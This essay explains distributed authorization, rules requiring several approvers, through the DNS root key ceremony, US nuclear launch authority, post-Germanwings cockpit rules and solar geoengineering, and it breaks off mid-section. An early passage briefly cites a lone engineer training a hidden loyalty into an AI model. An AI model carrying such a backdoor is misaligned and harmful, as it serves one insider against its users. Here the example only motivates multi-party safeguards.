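# Distributed authorization: requiring several approvals before anyone can capture, disable or weaponise a shared system

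## What distributed authorization requires

Distributed authorization is a rule that an action takes effect only if several separately controlled approvers consent. An approver may be a person, a public body or a machine. Banks use versions of the rule for large transfers, armed forces for handling nuclear weapons, and the engineers who run the internet's naming system for the cryptographic key at the top of that system. Designers usually keep it for a small class of actions, because each extra approver may wrongly refuse or fail to respond.

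The rule matters most for shared systems, which many parties depend on and a few can command. Someone acting alone could capture such a system, gaining lasting control against the interests of those who depend on it. For example, an engineer with sole charge of a widely used AI model could train a hidden loyalty into it while it kept serving its users as before. Someone acting alone could also disable a shared system. Signatures at the root of the internet's naming system expire within weeks, so anyone able to block their renewal could cut off every network that checks them. Or they could weaponise the system. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could in principle push another onto one.

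An action is irreversible when nobody can later restore the earlier position in time to matter. Launching a ballistic missile is irreversible, and so is stealing a secret, since nobody can make a thief forget a cryptographic key or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system). Mere suspicion that a key has been exposed can also make it permanently unusable. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), if staff lose track of a device carrying a new root key on its way to a secure site, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

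An action that is irreversible, or that could let someone capture the system, has to be checked before it happens. Review afterwards, by an auditor or a court, protects people either by undoing the harm or by deterring the next offender. It cannot undo an irreversible act. Deterrence works only on people who expect to be caught and punished, so it does little to prevent honest mistakes or harm by officials acting on false information. Review is even less reliable against capture, because whoever captures the system may end up in charge of the reviewers.

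### Access, advice and records

Authorization determines whether an action may go ahead, and is distinct from access, the ability to reach the controls. In *Pressing the Button*, a comparison of nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) draw a related distinction between legal or political authority and physical ability. The two-person rules common in nuclear forces divide the ability to act among several people, but in several countries one leader still holds the legal authority to give the order. Requiring several people to carry out an action therefore does not ensure that more than one person decides on it.

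Consultation is weaker than authorization because the people consulted cannot block the decision. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that the US Congress could require the president, time permitting, to confer with at least the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before using nuclear weapons. None of the three would need to have a veto, so the president could proceed even if they all objected. By contrast, any member of the North Atlantic Council can block NATO's collective use of nuclear weapons, which requires consensus. But requiring approval for one way of acting does not restrict the others, and the United States, Britain and France can each still use their own weapons independently.

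Logging helps others find out who did what and may make a wrongdoer hesitate, but it does not block any action.

### Thresholds, vetoes and waits

The general rule is a k-of-n threshold, under which any k of the n approvers can authorise an action. Under a 3-of-7 rule, any of 35 different trios can authorise an action, but two dishonest members cannot authorise anything by themselves. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1 refusals or absences, which is five in this case. Under a 5-of-7 rule, five members must approve an action and three can block it.

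The two-person rule sets k at two. Wellerstein (2018) reports in *Two-man rule* that the US Air Force intended it to stop anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing anything forbidden to one, by mistake or on purpose. In Titan II missile silos, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both at once. A dual-key arrangement also specifies who must approve. Two named parties hold one key each, and neither can replace the other with someone more agreeable. Lewis and Tertrais describe variants in which two people each hold part of a single code, or in which one chain of command controls the launchers and another the warheads.

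A veto is the power to block an action without the power to authorise it alone. Every member of an n-of-n group has one. A timelock enforces a wait between approval and effect, during which others can inspect or cancel the action. The internet's naming system uses a similar delay. Much of the software that checks the root's signatures will trust a new root key only after observing it in public for a set period, so anyone trying to introduce a false key this way would have to leave it publicly visible for that long. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the latest key as appearing on 11 January 2025 and gives 10 February as the date such software was due to start trusting it.

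The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the two-person version as control AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Under this control, an organisation enforces dual authorization for whichever privileged commands or other actions it chooses. NIST explains that the mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute", that they reduce the risk from insiders, and that rotating the duty makes collusion harder. It also warns organisations to consider the risk of such mechanisms "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety", but does not say how to settle that conflict.

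AC-3(2) is easy to satisfy. Two employees who report to the same manager would meet it, even though one order from that manager might get both to approve. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI from the most capable states, reproduces the control and adds to it. It emphasizes operations on protected models and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. It also calls for at least one custodian with the highest internal clearance to take part in any operation on the weights, which in effect gives the custodians as a group a veto over those operations.

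### The root key ceremony

The domain name system (DNS) turns names, such as those in web addresses, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Extensions called DNSSEC add digital signatures so that a device can check that an answer is genuine. The root key signing key (KSK) is at the top of this chain of trust. It signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone, the directory where every lookup ultimately starts. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's names, looks after the KSK through its IANA function. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026), a break in the chain of trust could send people to malicious sites without their realising it.

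IANA keeps the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, inside tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules. Each site has its own seven cryptographic officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes people directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, which operates the key, or Verisign, which controls the second key. The current officers for Virginia come from Australia, Sweden, Czechia, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Each officer takes home a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, but the credential that helps switch on the module stays in the box.

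A normal ceremony runs roughly as follows.

1. A month or two beforehand, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
2. IANA calls more than the necessary three officers, a margin that IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* puts down to travel problems such as delayed flights.
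3. A staff member, the ceremony administrator, enters the ceremony room and the safe room. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), the administrator may not go into either without an internal witness.
4. The administrator's guard key and the officer's own key together open each deposit box. Neither key opens it alone.
5. Three officers' credentials go into the module one at a time, and this activates the root key. The PIN for every smartcard is the same published number, 11223344, so the protection lies in holding the cards and keys and not in knowing a secret.
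6. The module signs Verisign's file. At least three officers must stay for as long as it is active.
7. IANA publishes the record. For IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) this included the annotated script, the signing logs and footage from three audit cameras.

The officers' power is narrow. IANA's policy allows the KSK to sign only the root's set of keys and a proof of possession of the KSK itself, so three officers cannot use a ceremony to redirect a website or delete a country's domain. No signature may last longer than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead. Three officers who conspired would still need the guard key and a way into the building, and staff who conspired would need three officers.

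Seven other volunteers hold recovery cards for use after a disaster. Any five of the cards can rebuild the key that unlocks the encrypted backups. The threshold is higher than for routine signing, which makes sense for a power that people should almost never use, but losing three cards would make recovery by this route impossible.

The arrangement is slow, and it has failed to run on time. On 11 February 2020, a day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in California could not open one of the safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, postponed the event and raised the possibility of moving it to the replica site in Virginia. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while staff guarded the room in shifts; it was the first delay in ten years. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, set the new start for 16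 February, a little over three days late, although no approver had objected. The delay did little harm because ICANN normally prepares signatures a quarter ahead.

The pandemic put more strain on the rule itself. Domain Incite (2020) reported that DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July without a ceremony that spring. ICANN moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California and kept attendance to a minimum. Four of the community representatives sent in their deposit-box keys, and ICANN and PTI staff acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The plan was to sign for three quarters at once, enough to last until the end of March 2021. IANA had amended its policy on 7 April, sixteen days before the ceremony, to cover making extra signatures in advance. The four representatives had consented, but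 the system's operators now held keys meant to stop them acting alone. The operator had largely arranged its own emergency power, a less demanding route to authorization for urgent cases.

In October 2026 ICANN replaced the system's root key for only the second time, having postponed the first replacement by a year, to October 2018. The new key, which IANA generated in April 2024, began signing on 11 October. The necessary approval came two months earlier, on 12 August, at the session in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), which produced the signatures for that quarter. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN declared on 15 October that the change had gone to plan, though it was looking into reports of effects on some systems.

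The operators also prepared "back-out" signatures, included in the February 2026 logs, which would have let them return to an earlier phase of the change. Their options for reversing it will end in stages. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the key's deletion for 29 April. The latest ceremony, held in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, produced the signatures for the first quarter of 2027.

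### The always/never dilemma

A demanding rule can work for the root key because most uses of the key are predictable months ahead. Even in an emergency, IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* allows about 48 to 72 hours between announcing a ceremony and holding it, whereas a commander who believes that missiles are on their way has only minutes to act.

The political scientist Peter Feaver named this problem the always/never dilemma. As Lewis and Tertrais summarise it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. The same tension exists wherever someone must approve a dangerous act. False authorization means an action goes ahead that should not have, while false refusal means a needed action is not approved in time, through dissent, absence or breakdown. Requiring more approvals guards against false authorization but, other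 things being equal, makes false refusal more likely. How harmful this trade-off is depends on the deadline and on which error does more damage.

There are four main positions on what to do about it:

- No one should ever be able to take an irreversible action on a shared system alone, and an emergency does not change that.
- In an emergency one accountable person must be able to decide, because a refusal or a delay can be as catastrophic as a wrongful act.
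- The rule should depend on the direction of the action, so that stopping a system is easy while starting it or changing it takes several approvals.
- It is better to remove the dangerous power, or the deadline that makes shared approval so costly, than to argue over who should hold the keys.

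## The case that no one should be able to act alone

The most widely applicable argument for stopping anyone from taking an irreversible action alone assumes that everyone means well. A more obvious reason is that some people are malicious.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the whole world. Even if all twenty want what is best for everyone, the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

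The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions, where the winner is whoever values the item most and has therefore probably overpaid. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same comparison. One of the clearer historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

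In the model, N agents consider an action whose true value is V. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. If the action is harmful, so that V is negative, an agent wrongly favours it with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then

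P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no agent is biased towards action, and V is −1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

A simpler example shows what a threshold adds. Five people can each act alone, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly favouring a harmful action. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that someone acts. If three of the five must approve, the action goes ahead only when at least three make the mistake together:

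10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

This assumes that their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same false report, they may well all be wrong at once.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to AI developers who race to be first because each trusts only its own safety measures.

### Remedies and the mirror problem

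Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways to achieve this.

One option is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This can be slow, and people who have heard the same facts may still disagree. Sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish a discovery that could help someone build a weapon.

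Another remedy is for each agent to discount their own judgement. An agent's choice to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so each agent should ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. In a case Bostrom and colleagues work out, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, an agent with sole power to act should do so on any estimate above 0. With two agents, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse is therefore not a flaw in agents as such. That is right, but the method requires a fair idea of how many others could act and how they are reasoning, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

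The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing law or hold a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed guidelines. Voting raises the problem of who gets a vote. If two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected are against, it seems wrong to count only the three votes.

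Distributed authorization is a way to enforce this last remedy. A norm restrains only those who accept it, but requiring several approvals also restrains someone who is certain that the other approvers are wrong.

But the unilateralist's curse alone does not show that an action should need several people's approval. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting the tallest person decide would also remove the group's bias towards action, though it would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. Because the curse arises when several people each hold the same power, it is a reason not to give that power to more people, but a much weaker reason to take it from a president or chief executive who is the only one holding it. The argument against a sole decision-maker is that several fallible judges, if their errors are independent, do better together than one does. The table gives the chances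 of error when each of five people misjudges a harmful or a good proposal with probability 0.1.

| Rule | A harmful action goes ahead | A good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen person decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

The bottom row shows the opposite problem to the curse. When every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and good actions are blocked as often as bad ones went ahead when any member could act alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest but mistaken view of the common good. The curse therefore doesn't justify requiring unanimity as a general rule. On these numbers,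 a majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single decision-maker, provided there is time to consult the members.

The most awkward objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. Another online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if past societies were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done some good by offsetting this.

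Neither reply solves the problem. A leak is irreversible, and a two-person rule for copying secret files would probably have stopped Ellsberg. Supporters of the strict view can limit the harm by applying the rule only to a short list of actions, such as launching a weapon or replacing a root key, where there are fewer examples of someone doing good by acting alone. If they extended the rule to every secret, it would also stop whistleblowers.

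### Why irreversibility favours waiting

The table gives the two errors equal weight, but wrongly approving an irreversible action is often worse than wrongly refusing one, because people can reconsider a refusal.

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 10. Acting now is worth 2 on average. Suppose also that a month's investigation would reveal whether the action is good or harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 1. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 9, or 5.4, since nobody would go ahead after learning that the action was harmful. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". If someone could undo the harm quickly and easily, they would have little reason to wait. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse still does some damage in reversible cases, since undoing mistakes wastes resources and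 rivals may keep reversing each other's actions.

This justifies a threshold above a bare majority. Requiring four of the five to approve lowers the chance of a false authorization to about 0.05% but raises the chance of a false refusal to 8%. That is worthwhile if the approvers can correct a wrong refusal next month.

It also creates a loophole, because if refusals are never final, whoever wants the action can keep asking. If the five judged each request afresh under a three-of-five rule, fifty attempts would raise the chance of a false authorization from 0.9% to 35%. Real people would mostly repeat their earlier answers, but they also get worn down, and some retire. A rule of this kind should therefore require new evidence before anyone can resubmit a proposal.

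The argument fails when waiting is irreversible. Once the last chance to deflect an asteroid has passed, nobody can reverse the decision to wait. Supporters of the strict view must then rely on their other arguments, and their opponents object most strongly in these cases.

### Sole control as a target

If one person can command a valuable system, others have a reason to bribe, threaten, deceive or rob that person, however wise and honest they are. The controller's family and staff become targets too. Sole control may also attract people who want the post for the wrong reasons, such as using an advanced AI system to help them seize political power.

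Requiring several approvals makes each approver less worth attacking. Someone who kidnapped one of the internet's cryptographic officers still could not activate the root key, and any other officer they approached might raise the alarm. The rule also protects the approvers, because each can truthfully say that they cannot comply alone. This protection works only if attackers know about the rule, which is a good reason to publish it.

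Requiring several approvals gives weaker protection against an attacker who wants to disable the system, because when the threshold is high, the attacker only has to stop a few approvers. The requirement also does not stop a thief who can copy a secret without asking anyone.

### The cockpit door

The airliner cockpit door is a well-documented case of a safeguard that gave one insider exclusive control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that could resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that pilots could lock and unlock from their seats. BEA's *Final Report* (2016), the French air accident investigators' account of the Germanwings crash, explains how that aircraft's door lock worked.

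To ask for entry, a crew member outside typed a code that sounded a buzzer in the cockpit, and a pilot could then unlock the door with a switch. A separate emergency code served as a fallback, a pre-set rule for when an approver cannot be reached, such as when the pilots are unconscious. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody inside responded, unlocked the door for five seconds. But a conscious pilot could still refuse entry by moving the switch to "lock", which cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this as often as necessary.

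On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24 UTC, according to the BEA's report. Twenty-nine seconds later the co-pilot, now alone, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit sounded at 9:34:31. The recorders then picked up calls on the cabin interphone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, from 9:39:30, violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not respond to any of this or to air traffic controllers. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 9:41:06, killing everyone on board.

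The BEA found that the co-pilot had acted deliberately while suffering from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. Two weeks earlier a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but neither the airline nor the authorities knew. On the outbound flight that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit.

An earlier warning came in November 2013, when the autopilot of a LAM Mozambique airliner was set to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit. The voice recorder picked up knocking and calls from outside. Thirty-three people died. The BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". The designers of the post-2001 cockpit door rules had allowed for pilots falling ill, but the BEA found that they had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

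Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a temporary recommendation, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It advised airlines to reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit and to keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. A flight attendant would usually step in when one pilot left. The Germanwings Task Force (2015), a group of experts convened for the European Commission, recommended keeping the measure and evaluating it after a year. It noted that airlines in many countries already used the procedure and had reported no problems.

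Pilots disliked the two-person cockpit recommendation, and the British pilots' union, BALPA (2016), opposed any such rule. EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports that 86% of the roughly 3,800 answers came from individual pilots. To keep them from outweighing the other respondents, EASA analysed a weighted group of 268 that included every airline, national authority and trade association that had replied. Of these, 81 found the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents complained of new security and safety risks, distraction, and extra work and stress for cabin crew. EASA warned that the answers might not be representative, and a survey of opinions cannot measure how many disasters a rule prevents.

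EASA nevertheless relaxed the recommendation in July 2016. The new text, reproduced in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016), let airlines decide for themselves after considering matters such as psychological screening, staff turnover and support for pilots. Germany's airlines abandoned the two-person rule in April 2017. Their association said the rule did not increase security and created other risks (DW, *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that one risk was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", which might give an attacker in the cabin an opportunity.

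On 18 May 2026, EASA again made two-person cockpit occupancy its preferred approach. Its bulletin, *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), cites a Lufthansa flight in February 2024 that carried 205 people and flew on autopilot for ten minutes while its co-pilot lay unconscious and alone in the cockpit (Stambaugh, 2025, *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*). EASA says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines shows no added risk from the practice large enough to outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and national authorities may accept an alternative if the airline shows that it is equally safe.

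The flight attendant in this arrangement can open the door, so the pilot inside no longer decides alone whether anyone else can intervene. The pilot does not need the attendant's approval to change altitude, and could hardly wait for it in an emergency. The BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought, but it pointed out that suicide remained possible even with two pilots in the cockpit. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground with the co-pilot present, killing 44 people.

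The case therefore supports only the narrower claim that a safeguard against outsiders should not let a single insider shut out every colleague who could correct a mistake or stop a crime. It does not show that the doors were a mistake. The BEA considered several redesigns, including a key that a pilot leaving the cockpit would carry, but recommended none of them because it judged hijacking the greater threat.

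### Solar geoengineering

Regulators can change the rules for a cockpit, but no regulator has that power over some actions that would affect the whole world, and those actions can't be put behind a lock.

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The method that causes most concern about countries acting alone is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release tiny particles at high altitude. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024), an article by Josh Horton, puts its direct cost in the tens of billions of dollars a year. It lists ten countries with aerospace industries that could support a large programme, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, and says the task is beyond companies or individuals. Perhaps only the United States and China could carry it through if other countries opposed it.

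The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more states become able to act alone. If each state independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 19% with two states and 65% with ten. States may also want different things, which the model leaves out. Cooling the planet is cheap compared with cutting emissions, so whichever country wants the coolest climate could impose it on everyone else. The economist Martin Weitzman designed a voting rule for this "free driver" problem. Better information would not solve it, since the country acting alone might be right about its own interests.

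Horton still thinks that deployment by one state is less likely than people often claim. The benefits would be slow, uncertain and shared with the whole world, while the harms would soon fall on the state itself and might include sanctions or even military strikes. A government that wanted to deploy would more likely look for partners. This forecast is reasonable for a cautious government, but less so for one facing deadly heat or seeking a strategic advantage. Deterrence also differs from authorization, because other countries could punish a deployment but the state would not need their consent. CEPA's *Cooling the Planet* warns that neighbours suffering crop failures might treat a deployment as a hostile act, and that international law does not regulate most of these techniques.

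How far the strict view applies depends partly on how long the programme runs. The particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so stopping a short trial would reverse much of its effect. After decades of deployment, a sudden stop would quickly bring back the warming the particles had hidden, so the world would have to carry on or wind down slowly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes interventions on this scale as having implications that could last for centuries.

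Private companies have entered the field. Just Security reported in late 2025 that the head of Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, had promised not to deploy them without approval from governments. The promise is voluntary and does not specify which governments, or how many, would have to agree. If one government's approval were enough, the company could supply the technology to a single state, which could then decide for everyone.

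National efforts to prevent unilateral deployment of solar geoengineering could also make it easier. The newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026) summarised a report from the American Council for Capital Formation, which calls on the United States to lead research and regulation and warns of the risks if China advances first. The report also calls for international governance to make unilateral deployment less likely. But if a country builds up its own capability to avoid depending on a rival's restraint, one more state could act alone.

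Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2026) calls who decides, and how, by far the hardest question in the field. Requiring every country's consent would give each a veto and recreate the mirror problem on a global scale. A small group of rich states could satisfy a three-approver rule and still impose its choice on everyone else.

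## The case for a single decision-maker in an emergency

Supporters of a single decision-maker base their case on emergencies that leave little time to decide. Governments could spend years arguing about whether to cool the planet, but a president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way has only minutes, after which having waited may be as irreversible as having acted. Supporters argue that someone must be able to decide in time, and that it should be one person whom everybody can identify beforehand and hold responsible afterwards.

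The main real example is the US president's "sole authority" to order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president need not consult anyone and can go ahead even if every adviser objects. The rule covers a first strike as well as retaliation. A president considering a first strike may have days to think, so the usual argument for sole authority, that there is no time, may not apply.

### How the decision came to rest with the president

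Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the earliest arrangement for using the atomic bomb, the United States and Britain promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. President Harry Truman was less involved in the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki than people often suppose. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page on the history website The President and the Bomb, explains that Truman informally accepted plans already under way and gave no written approval. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved the strike order.

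On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, replied the same day with a new rule that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". President Truman told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

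Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a way to prevent their use. Truman enforced it by leaving the bombs with a civilian agency and refusing most of the armed forces' requests for them, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. It became written policy only in September 1948, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which reserved the decision to the president. Four months earlier, the secretary of the army had pointed out that nobody had settled who would decide, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might use the bomb on their own initiative.

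Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. The British veto lapsed after the war, and in 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee went to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. He received only a statement that Truman wanted to keep him informed.

Speed became the main justification for giving one person the decision during the Cold War. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how this happened. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, while the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to get orders to its forces. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach the president in time. This made retaliation more certain, but it meant that several officers could each start a nuclear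 war. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible.

President Lyndon Johnson cut these orders back in 1968 on the unanimous advice of the security officials present, and later administrations withdrew the other advance permissions, the last known one in 1992. Better warning and communications had made it practical to return the decision to one person. In a November 2024 report to Congress, the Pentagon reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment".

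### From warning to launch

A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes about 15, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). The American system is designed to get an order to the forces before those missiles land. The table combines timings from Blair and Knight-Boyle.

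| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and alert the command centres | Almost at once |
| Assessment | Warning crews judge whether North America is under attack | Within three minutes of the first reports |
| Conference | The Pentagon's command centre connects the president to the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and to any advisers it can reach | The briefing may last only 30 seconds |
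| Decision | The president chooses a prepared strike, asks for a different one or waits | Six minutes or less (Blair); under ten (Knight-Boyle) |
| Authentication | The president gives a code from a card called the "biscuit" | A few seconds |
| Order | The command centre sends a coded message of about 150 characters, which includes the codes that unlock the weapons | One or two minutes |
| Launch | Crews compare the message with codes in their safes and fire | About two minutes after the order for land-based missiles, 15 for submarines |

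Nobody can recall or disarm missiles after launch. Ground radars, which provide a separate check on the satellites, may not pick up an incoming missile until about ten minutes into its flight, so the president might decide before the radars confirm the attack.

The president may not get the advice that the conference is supposed to provide. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, key advisers often failed to get the call in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. This is a reason to doubt that advisers would restrain a rash president. It also supports the case for sole authority, because a rule requiring an adviser's consent would have failed on the same occasions.

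False alarms are the other danger. Blair recounts that in 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was called in the night and told that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again and told that there were 2,200. He was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when a third call informed him that it was a mistake. A second approver would have heard the same false report, so the incident is a stronger argument against the deadline than against a single decision-maker.

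### Many people to launch, one to decide

The launch itself takes several people. A submarine needs four officers, and a crew for land-based missiles has two, who must turn their keys together. The crews check that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise, and officers in an underground bunker would know almost nothing about why the president had given it.

The voting rule for land-based missiles shows how little the system relies on the crews' judgement. A squadron has 50 missiles and five crews. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one "vote", and any two of the five votes launch the missiles. The launch would go ahead even if three crews, six officers in all, refused. Blocking an order takes four crews. In principle four officers could do it, one in each of those crews, because either officer can spoil a crew's vote.

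Suppose that each crew had a 30% chance of refusing the order or being out of action, independently of the others. If all five had to vote for a launch, it would fail 83% of the time. With two votes enough, it fails only when at least four crews drop out:

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.031, or about 3%.

The low threshold allows a valid order to be carried out even if enemy warheads kill some crews or others refuse on grounds of conscience. It adds little risk of an unauthorised launch, because the crews do not have the unlock codes until the order arrives. This is good design for anyone who thinks the president's decision should be final.

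Any check on the president would have to come earlier, at the command centre. Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. When the president wakes the military, no missile is in the air and officers can take their time. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected order should ask for more information and bring in senior officials rather than say no. Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order.

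Blair finds this unconvincing. The Pentagon would normally send the order straight to the crews, so Strategic Command would receive it when they did, and a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. The duty to refuse also covers only illegal orders, and a terrible order may be legal. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime, but that there was little protection against one who acted erratically in a war. War makes a strike easier to justify legally. In Weaver's example, killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

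Officials have twice tried to improvise a check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if President Richard Nixon ordered a launch. In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked to be called if a nuclear order came. None of these men had the authority to stop a launch, and officers would not have been obliged to wait for them.

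### The arguments for sole authority

In *NC3 Decision Making* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), Wellerstein (2019) identifies four arguments for letting one person decide. He opposes sole authority but takes some of these arguments seriously.

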